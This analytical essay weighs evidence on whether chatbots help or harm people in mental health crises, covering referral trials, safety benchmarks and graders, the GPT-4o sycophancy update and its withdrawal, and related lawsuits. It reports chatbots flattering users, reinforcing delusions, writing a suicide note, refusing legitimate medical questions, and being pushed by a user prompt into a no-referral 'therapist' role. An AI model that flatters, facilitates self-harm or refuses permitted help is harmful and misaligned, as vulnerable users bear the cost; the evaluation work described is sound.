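The Koko trial is the most useful evidence on the third step, whether people make contact. The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions, and the classifier later flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then kept using the app as usual. The app asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% chose "very likely".

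The rest of the treatment group saw a menu of common worries about crisis services, with a short answer to each. Users who feared that a call would bring the police could tap that worry and read that this happens in less than 1% of cases. Of these reluctant users, 53.1% said they just wanted to chat, 42.5% didn't want the police involved and 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense.

Five hours later, the app asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes. On these figures, the menu led to one extra contact for every 11 people in the treatment group. But 58.7% of participants didn't answer. If none of them had tried a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra contact for every 23 people.

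This is a good result for a few lines of text, though it relies on what people told an app that had just urged them to get help. One of the researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko. Because both groups saw the list of services, the trial measured the effect of asking people about it and answering their worries. It can't show how many people contacted a service because of the list, since some might have done so anyway.

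Combining the results gives a rough idea of how many people drop out before trying a service. Of 1,000 people in crisis, Koko's classifier would find about 640. If those 640 behaved like the control group, between 100 and 250 would try a service.

A Dutch trial inspired by this one found no increase in contact. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline. Around 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) describes the trial, which included 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of making contact. Half got general advice, and half got a message that addressed their own reason for not making contact. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of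 those with the tailored message clicked on a link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data don't rule out a small benefit.

People who received the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale). The trial would have looked successful if it had measured only intentions.

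About a third of each group clicked on the link, which is surprising because all of them had said they were reluctant. One possible reason is that the last page had only two buttons, one to exit and one to reach the helpline. If so, making contact easy may work better than trying to persuade people to make it. This is only a guess, because the trial didn't vary the buttons and its volunteers may differ from other visitors.

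The most common reason people gave for hesitating to seek help was that their problems weren't serious enough, even though all of them had scored in the severe range. Koko's menu left this worry out because the researchers couldn't be sure that a given user was wrong about it. A chatbot with weeks of someone's messages might address it better, but neither trial tested a generative chatbot. Research on this step is scarce. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes only three that tested messages to people whose posts or answers online suggested a risk of suicide.

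### What happens after contact

The last two steps depend on the helplines. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review of research from 1990 to 2018, accepted studies without a comparison group so that it could include surveys and administrative records. It also counted many things as outcomes, including callers' mood and satisfaction, later self-harm, and even the referrals that helplines made. As with an Ash user's lower depression score, a caller's better mood at the end of a call may not be due to the call, since some callers would have felt calmer an hour later anyway.

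Better evidence is hard to collect because leaving half the calls unanswered for comparison would be unethical, and anonymous helplines can't easily find out what happened to a caller. Even when a call helps, it may not lead to treatment. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite research in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier to seeking help.

Helplines also have limited capacity. The Dutch helpline had about 151,000 phone and chat conversations in all of 2022. If ChatGPT referred 1.8 million users in a week and a tenth of them made contact, helplines worldwide would have 180,000 more conversations that week. Some would be with people the system had flagged by mistake, and those conversations could lengthen the wait for someone in danger.

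For chatbots, there isn't even a figure for how many people contact a helpline after a referral. OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations reports how well ChatGPT's responses comply with the company's policies, but not how many users went on to contact a helpline. The company could count clicks on helpline links fairly easily, though that would miss anyone who dialled the number on another phone.

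### Advice that Sophie Rottenberg received

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend searched her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with NPR. Rottenberg had used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications. She had also used a prompt popular on Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. The prompt told the chatbot not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else’s final*.

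When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT still told her to seek professional support, make a safety plan and list emergency contacts, and gave her the number of the American crisis line, 988. It is unclear whether she ever called. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points.

The advice also missed what she needed most. Rottenberg already had a therapist, a close friend, and parents who were looking after her, but she hadn't told any of them that she was suicidal. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT should have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it. The advice would have counted as a success in a tally of referrals. The same log also shows a grave failure by ChatGPT, which refused twice and then wrote the note that Rottenberg left for her parents.

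Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her and might still be alive. She may be right, because confiding in Harry could have relieved just enough pressure for her daughter to keep the secret. But Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her condition and might have told nobody even without the chatbot. One case can't settle whether the death was attributable to ChatGPT, but it shows that a person can get repeated advice to seek help and die without anyone around her knowing she was in danger.

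### Telling someone else

OpenAI has since added a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen, so making contact isn't left to the user alone. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree it is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason for concern and asks them to check in on the user. The message doesn't include any of the conversation.

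This could help the many people who see a helpline number and do nothing. The human review should also reduce false alarms, which matter more here than when ChatGPT only shows a number. But the feature works only for people who turn it on in advance, and Rottenberg, who wanted everything kept private, probably wouldn't have. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users can switch to an account with no contact, and that someone whose chosen contact doesn't accept may feel worse. The warning could also lead some users to stop mentioning suicide, since many of the reluctant Koko users feared that the police would come.

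Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often any of this happens. The company told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but didn't say how many people had turned it on or how often staff had notified a contact. Even those figures wouldn't show whether the contact checked in, or whether doing so helped.

### When a referral counts as a benefit

Showing a user a helpline number is only a surrogate outcome. A company can count referrals in *B* if it has evidence that more people reached help than would have with the comparator, and that this kind of help makes people better off. It can't count referrals from an upgrade that shows the same helpline number to the same users as the previous model, even if the helpline saves many lives.

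The Koko trial provides evidence that its own menu led to between 44 and 91 extra contacts per 1,000 flagged users. There is no comparable figure for how much each contact helps. The Dutch trial is a reason not to fill such gaps with people's stated intentions, because intentions improved in that trial but clicks did not.

Referrals are more useful as a minimum requirement. A model that doesn't offer help to someone who describes a plan to die has failed, whatever that person does next, so it makes sense for a release test or a law on crisis protocols to require a referral. But a test shouldn't give credit for every referral, because a model that showed a helpline after every sad remark would then get the highest score, and its users would soon learn to skip the message. Users who just want to chat might stop confiding in the model, which would give the company fewer chances to notice when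 they were in danger.

Wilcox would like a trained person to be able to join the conversation. The company would then know that the user had reached someone, and would only need to find out whether that person helped. It could randomly offer some users in crisis a counsellor in the chat and show the others a helpline, as it does now. A week later, it could ask both groups about suicidal thoughts. Nobody in the trial would get less help than ChatGPT offers today.

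## What tests with simulated users measure before release

A company cannot test the effect of offering a counsellor to a random half of its users until after launch. Before then, its evidence comes mostly from simulated conversations, in which a script or a second language model plays someone in distress. The release decision can therefore take into account little beyond what these tests score. If they score only dangerous replies, the company has no estimate of benefit to weigh against the harm, so it ends up deciding on harm alone, even if nobody chose that rule.

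### OpenAI's baseline tests

OpenAI has long tested its models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to the baseline tests for future releases. It publishes results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model. Another language model graded the replies, and each score is the share of replies that didn't break OpenAI's policies.

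| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

This measures only harm, since a warm, useful reply scores the same as a curt one that breaks no rule. OpenAI released the August version before the first two tests existed and ran them on it afterwards, so nobody deciding on the launch could have known that it would fail almost three-quarters of the hard psychosis cases. A similar gap in testing allowed the release of a flattering update to GPT-4o earlier that year.

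OpenAI builds the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a model that fails 7% of them will fail far fewer ordinary conversations, and the failure rates aren't estimates of *H*. They are more useful for comparing versions. On the psychosis test, the share of bad replies fell by about 90% between August and October, while OpenAI estimates that it fell by 65% in live traffic. For emotional reliance, the figures are about 95% and 80%. For self-harm, bad replies fell by about 60% on one large test and 65% in live traffic, though other new safeguards contributed to the drop in live traffic. The test results and live traffic therefore moved in the same direction, but the tests overstated two of the three improvements. OpenAI judged both sets of replies by its own policies, so this agreement can't show that users fared better.

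OpenAI gives no pass mark for these tests in the addendum. It released GPT-5.1 even though it reported that the default version did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October model, though better than the August one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes numerical thresholds for biological capabilities, such as 31% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It mentions a "safety bar" for the model's replies but gives no number for it, and in the mental health section it reports only that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

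In practice, published results compare each new model with the previous one. That is the right comparison for an upgrade, but without a fixed limit, a company can accept a slight decline at each release until the declines add up. OpenAI has a reason to avoid a permanent pass mark, since it keeps changing its policies, graders and test cases. It warns that scores from different system cards aren't generally comparable, so 95% may be harder to reach next year than this year. A company could avoid this problem by keeping one set of cases and one grader unchanged alongside the new ones.

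The newer tests use simulated users who react to the model's replies, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Digital Trends reports that an earlier model scored 86% in long self-harm conversations, against roughly 99% for the newer ones. This is a large improvement, but the share of conversations with a failure can be much higher than the share of messages that fail. If each message had an independent 1% chance of breaking policy, 39% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one bad reply (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would go wrong, but those that did would contain several bad replies. A company setting a limit on severe harm needs the rate per conversation as well as the rate per message.

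The Astra card includes helpfulness to some extent. OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpfully it answers legitimate ones, and Astra improves on its predecessors in both respects, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Testing for a Pareto improvement is convenient because nobody has to decide how much added helpfulness would justify one unsafe reply. But the test can't settle whether to release a model that is safer but less helpful than its predecessor, which is the case where the harm-only rule and the net rule lead to different decisions.

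### Points for helping

VERA-MH is an open-source test that covers only suicide risk. Bentley (2026) reports a validation study of it. According to *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival benchmark, VERA-MH consists of 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. A model gets no credit in VERA-MH for helping someone through a divorce, and it can refuse to discuss divorce without lowering its score. This design is sensible for checking whether a model stays under a ceiling on severe harm, because supportive replies can't offset a dangerous one. But VERA-MH doesn't try to measure whether a chatbot makes anyone better, so it can't supply *B*.

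OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies, although people also ask chatbots about everyday stress or how to support a relative. OpenAI designed the benchmark partly to fill this gap. It has 1,215 synthetic conversations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Of these, 53.5% involve no acute problem, 18.2% are severe and 28.3% are emergencies. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion describes something a reply might do and carries between −10 and +10 points, depending on its clinical importance. A model can gain points for asking a useful question and lose them for reinforcing a delusion.

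This amounts to a net rule for replies. The points give *B* and *H* the common scale they otherwise lack, but the points are based on clinicians' judgements of what matters in a conversation rather than on patient outcomes. The average score also depends on the mix of conversations. OpenAI's researchers warn that this mix doesn't reflect how often topics come up in ChatGPT, so the score can't estimate *B* − *H* for its users. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on MentalHealthBench next to the one on simulated users, so the company now reports both kinds of test at release.

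HealthBench, OpenAI's older benchmark for medical questions in general, shows how such points become a score:

score for one conversation = points for all the criteria the reply meets ÷ total positive points available

Penalties reduce only the numerator, so a bad enough reply scores below zero. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations that concern mental health. Three language models from different companies graded every reply.

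| Model | All 610 conversations | 119 hard conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.408 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 0.351 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.000 |

The first five are statistically tied. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored zero on the hard conversations because of clipping. Its margin of error is also zero, which would be very unlikely unless its average before clipping was negative. Its penalties on these conversations evidently outweighed its credits, but the published score doesn't show by how much.

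### Two models with the same average

Averaging can hide more than clipping does. For example, a hypothetical test might offer 20 points for helpful behaviour in each of 1,000 conversations and deduct 10 for encouraging a suicidal user.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scoring 12 points | 1,000 | 977 |
| Conversations scoring 13 points | 0 | 22 |
| Conversations scoring −10 points | 0 | 1 |
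| Total points | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Any reply that encourages suicide? | No | Yes |

Model B's terrible reply puts it 22 points behind Model A, and it makes up the difference with slightly warmer replies in 22 other conversations. If the benchmark raised negative scores to zero in each conversation, rather than only in the final average, the terrible reply would count the same as a useless one and Model B would outscore Model A by 12,010 points to 12,000.

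Model B fails a separate worst-case limit, such as "no reply may encourage suicide". This limit applies the first condition of a capped net rule to a test. OpenAI already uses this kind of measure for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. In one of its tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

Model A's clean record may be luck. By the rule of three, no failures in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, three times the rate observed in Model B. So the limit doesn't reliably rank two models. Its main use is to make staff read the bad reply, which they could have overlooked if they had seen only the average. They can then find out what provoked it and run hundreds of variations on that conversation with both models.

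Average scores on real benchmarks can also hide failures in rare but serious cases. Only 19 of the 610 HealthBench-Psych conversations are mainly about suicide or self-harm, while 112 are about mental health around pregnancy and birth. If a model with an average of 0.62 dropped to zero on all 19, its average would fall by about 0.02, which is roughly the margin of error on the top scores. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) used a different selection from HealthBench and found that only about three of 332 mental health conversations (0.9%) were about psychosis. It recommends reporting results by domain and by type of failure.

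In K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues report scores for handling risk separately from overall scores. They tested 33 models in 125 configurations, varying the instructions and reasoning settings, on 200 simulated patients, most of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Overall scores ran from 81 to 99 out of 100, but scores for handling risk ran from 52 to 96. Most of the difference came from whether the model asked about the danger, where scores ranged from 22 to 93. Almost all configurations scored close to perfect on supportive language. OpenAI's researchers likewise found that models still have trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. A company that looked only at the overall score would therefore miss that asking about risk is the skill that most needs work.

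### Refusals and long answers

A test that gives points for helping can also detect a model that avoids harm by refusing to answer. Claude Opus 5 refused to reply in 10 of the 610 HealthBench-Psych conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused in 3, while the other 18 models never refused. Opus 5 mostly refused questions about psychiatric medication and requests written as if by clinicians, and Fable 5's refusals all concerned neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's. Flathers and colleagues graded the refusals like any other reply, and the refusals scored around zero or below, whereas a test that looked only for dangerous content would have passed them.

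Leaving out the refusals would raise Opus 5's score only from 0.620 to 0.631, which is within the margin of error. These tests also ran through the developer interface, without added instructions from OpenAI or anyone else. Models can also withhold help in less visible ways than outright refusal, such as answering every sad remark with a helpline number. OpenAI cautions that some of its GPT-6 Luna model's high scores for resisting jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

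Giving credit for helping distorts scores in a different way, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, even though someone in distress may well prefer a shorter one. Flathers and colleagues found that the newest model in three leading families scored below its predecessor, and concluded that general progress doesn't automatically make models better at mental health conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, shorter replies may explain most of the decline. In OpenAI's results across all of HealthBench, it trails GPT-5.5 by 2.8 points out of 100 on the raw score, but its replies are about a quarter shorter, and it leads by 0.5 once OpenAI adjusts for length.

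### An outside test of 77 models

Companies choose which of their own results to publish, so outside tests deserve extra weight. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, published the largest independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations in which 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 variants of models from eight developers. To make the simulations more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information about real conversations that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

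Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely than older ones to help users reach human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is strong evidence that developers can greatly reduce dangerous replies. Since one of the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in only about 2% of conversations, a company whose model did so in a third of them couldn't argue that the problem was unavoidable.

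The remaining failures tend to occur when the user presents the problem as a task. Recent models will still help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggest that the writing is about the user, and they occasionally help with a farewell note, as ChatGPT did for Sophie Rottenberg. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios's *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that models aren't good at detecting distress in such requests and "they'll still help with the task." A stricter rule would also turn away novelists and people writing about a friend's death, so a company needs to measure what it loses by refusing these requests.

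Transluce also compared consumer apps with the versions that developers use. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps weren't generally safer. This weakens the argument that poor test results matter less because the finished product has extra protections. OpenAI, for instance, runs many of its safety tests on the model alone. Expecting the whole system to do better is reasonable, but a company should test that before relying on it.

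Even this evaluation can't rule out rare, severe failures. If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650. A variant that never failed in the test could still fail in up to about 0.5% of similar conversations, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the same 157 users appear repeatedly.

### Who grades the replies

Language models do most of the grading because no company could pay clinicians to read a million messages before every release. In HealthBench-Psych, the three graders ranked the 20 models in almost the same order but differed in strictness. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores about 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, seven times the gap between the first and fifth models. The choice of grader therefore hardly affects which model looks best, but it could easily decide whether a model meets a fixed release threshold.

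AI graders may also be least reliable on the qualities that matter here. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four of them with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The models systematically gave higher scores than the experts. They were reliable on how informative a reply was, less precise on empathy and somewhat unreliable on safety. OpenAI wrote MentalHealthBench, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results.

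Replacing the grader with clinicians wouldn't remove the disagreement. In the company mpathic's mPACT test, GeekWire reports, trained clinicians record both helpful and harmful behaviour in each reply. But when experts judged replies for OpenAI in 2025, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, where two people answering at random would agree half the time. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk in 65.7% of cases, but agreed in 98.2% on whether the model had shown sound clinical judgement.

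Vowels and colleagues' automated grader matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, more often than individual clinicians matched each other (89.4%), because a consensus smooths out individual quirks. A high agreement figure can therefore hide doubt among experts about the right answer. A company that sets a pass mark at 95% is making a finer distinction than its experts can make, unless it restricts the test to replies that nearly all of them would condemn. That restriction would be sensible anyway when setting a limit on severe harm.

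### Patients who cannot recover

Simulated users may also differ from real people in a crisis. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with real people in 50 conversations with a chatbot called Amanda, and the two groups' language overlapped substantially. But the studies that produced those conversations had not let people at risk continue, so the comparison leaves out the people the benchmark is about, whom the trials of therapy bots also excluded.

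Tests with simulated users measure a chatbot's replies, but even a realistic simulation can't show whether a real person would sleep better or call a friend the next day. A good reply, like a referral, is only a surrogate for such outcomes. Replies that feed delusions are very likely harmful, so a low rate of them is worth requiring even without proof of how much harm it prevents. High scores for helpful replies are harder to trust as evidence of benefit, because two chatbots can seem equally empathic and still differ in how much they relieve depression, as Nancy and ChatGPT did.

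A company could test whether models that score higher on MentalHealthBench help users more. It would randomly assign willing users to one of two versions of a model with clearly different scores, then compare their symptoms some months later. If users of the higher-scoring version did no better, the company would have no grounds for counting the extra points in *B*.

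## GPT-4o: reported deaths, reported help and the decisions to release and withdraw it

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on a small share of users before a full launch. Those users liked the update and OpenAI released it, but four days later the company began withdrawing it. GPT-4o itself, which some people blame for deaths and others credit with saving their lives, stayed available until February 2026, apart from a short break in August 2025.

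### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before an update. Standard tests covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests covered malicious requests and questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which it gave the new version to a few users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how much they used it.

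The standard tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no hands-on tester explicitly reported sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

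In its review, OpenAI was in effect using user approval as its measure of *B*, with no measure of the harm that flattery might do. Approval was a particularly bad measure because people often like being flattered, and it helped the faulty update pass the review. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

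The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If 0.07% of them showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated that October, about 350,000 people were in the group that flattery might harm most. If an A/B test had included 100,000 users (an illustrative number), about 70 would have been in that group, too few to affect the average rating much.

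The rollback was an easy decision. OpenAI had a less flattering version ready, and users lost very little by going back to it, so the company didn't need to weigh benefits against harms.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was staff's impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This veto resembles the ceiling in a capped net rule, because users' approval can't override it. But it has no fixed threshold, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI should have used it.

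Press reports suggest that missing tests weren't the only problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises reporting by The New York Times that ChatGPT's managers judged success by how many users came back each day and week. According to this account, they overrode an internal team that had warned about sycophancy in a planned update. This and OpenAI's version can both be true if the warning came from outside the hands-on testing or concerned a different update. If the team warned about the April update, better tests alone wouldn't have prevented the launch, because managers had the relevant evidence and gave it too little weight.

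### Removal, return and retirement

The rollback returned users to a March version that was still sycophantic, according to *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. In August 2025, as media reports of delusions among users mounted, OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users objected that it quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Sam Altman said that some users loved the model but that it was harming others in ways they didn't want. He promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being.

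OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Only three months before restoring GPT-4o, the company had concluded that it had relied too much on users' approval. The subscribers knew GPT-4o much better than the people in the A/B test had known the April update, but long experience doesn't necessarily help someone notice their own delusion or emotional reliance.

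Limiting GPT-4o to subscribers reduced the number of people exposed to it, but didn't screen out those at risk. Users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. Many of the people most attached to it were probably willing to do that.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and the announcement did not change developers' access. OpenAI's public reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that the company had improved the personality of newer models. According to Mint, officials also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm had been difficult to contain.

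Low use doesn't show whether a model does more good than harm. If 99% of users leave, *B* and *H* both shrink, but *B* − *H* could still be positive or negative for those who remain. Low use can justify retiring a model on other grounds, such as freeing staff to work on the models that most people use, which OpenAI also mentioned. But use of GPT-4o had fallen partly because OpenAI had made it hard to reach. Only OpenAI's internal reason for retiring the model was about harm.

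### Reported deaths and crises

The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, according to Digital Trends. The count, from October 2026, includes some cases involving models other than GPT-4o. The New York Times had earlier found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, as Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal it had compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o.

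These counts probably overlap, and each depends on someone telling a journalist or a support group. The large share of cases involving GPT-4o is also weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because GPT-4o would account for many of the cases even if all models were equally risky. It was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, and ChatGPT receives about 71% of all web traffic to generative AI, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*.

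### The Raine case and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for homework, and gradually began to confide in it. He died by suicide about seven months after he started using it. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. Adam died about two weeks before the April update, so their allegations do not involve the version that OpenAI withdrew.

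In one conversation that PolitiFact quotes, Adam wrote that his brother was friends only with the side of him that Adam chose to show. ChatGPT replied that it had seen all of him, including his darkest thoughts, and was still his friend. The transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. Adam's parents allege that such replies contributed to his death, which OpenAI denies.

OpenAI says that Adam had risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke the company's terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

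The earlier risk factors make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they don't settle the question, because many people at high risk survive. The terms of use are relevant to who is responsible, but they can't show what caused the death. The 100 referrals are a surrogate outcome. They show that the chatbot detected signs of danger many times, but they didn't prevent his death.

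OpenAI argues in its court filing that, if anything caused Adam's death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, among other things. The argument applies only if the court finds that there was a cause, so OpenAI isn't admitting that his use of ChatGPT played a part, although the wording taken literally would imply that it did.

### The lawsuits so far

In February 2026, a California court decided to handle the suits against OpenAI together. The Wall Street Journal counted 13 suits, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers suits first filed in Los Angeles and San Francisco. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan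 Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service, which affects how strict a standard OpenAI has to meet. The suits are pending, so their claims about ChatGPT's effects on people remain allegations.

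Eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI claimed, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The eight states cite examples of suicide and delusion, but they focus on what the company told the public. A state might therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

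The rise from about a dozen coordinated suits to 33 doesn't show that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, because people sue months or years after an event and news of one suit can prompt others. Not every suit is about a distressed user. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, though prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

Two of the suits filed in October 2026 bear on the decision to keep GPT-4o and then retire it. One concerns Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, who died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI retired the model. Her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to take less medication than her doctor had prescribed. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over claims ChatGPT advised Amazon engineer* reports that OpenAI expressed sympathy and pointed out that she had used an older version. OpenAI argued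 that newer versions are better at recognising potentially serious situations. This may well be true, but OpenAI already offered newer models at the time, so its reply raises the question of why it still offered the old one.

The other suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems. The suit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the conversations convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The suit says Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ordinary accounts six weeks earlier, so if the allegations are right, a later model was probably involved.

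### People who say GPT-4o helped them

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. He also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and inspiring him to repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he heard that OpenAI was retiring the model, and called the decision evil. He said thousands of people believe they are alive because of it.

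Like the Replika students, Estrella can't know what he would have done that night without the chatbot. Other parts of his account are easier to check, since his parents could say whether he had been in touch more. His experience also differs from the isolation that some Character.AI and Replika users reported. His testimony deserves about as much weight as that of a family who believe ChatGPT caused a death, because both may have thousands of messages as evidence but neither can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

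Anina Lampret, a 50-year-old former family therapist in Cambridge, England, said that her GPT-4o persona, Jayce, made her feel understood and more confident. She feared that losing the model could lead some users to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions that included demands to keep it. According to The Decoder, a Syracuse University researcher analyzed posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that about 27% showed clear emotional attachment to the model. The other posts may have come from people who wanted it for writing or other work, or who didn't mention their feelings.

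The petitions and posts show how much people wanted to keep GPT-4o, but not how they fared without it. The public might not notice if Lampret's fear came true. Mint suggests that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. If that group numbered 500,000 and had the world's average suicide rate, about 11 of them would die by suicide in any three months without a change of model. If the retirement raised their risk by half over that period, five or six more would die, and their families would have little reason to link the deaths to a model that was no longer available.

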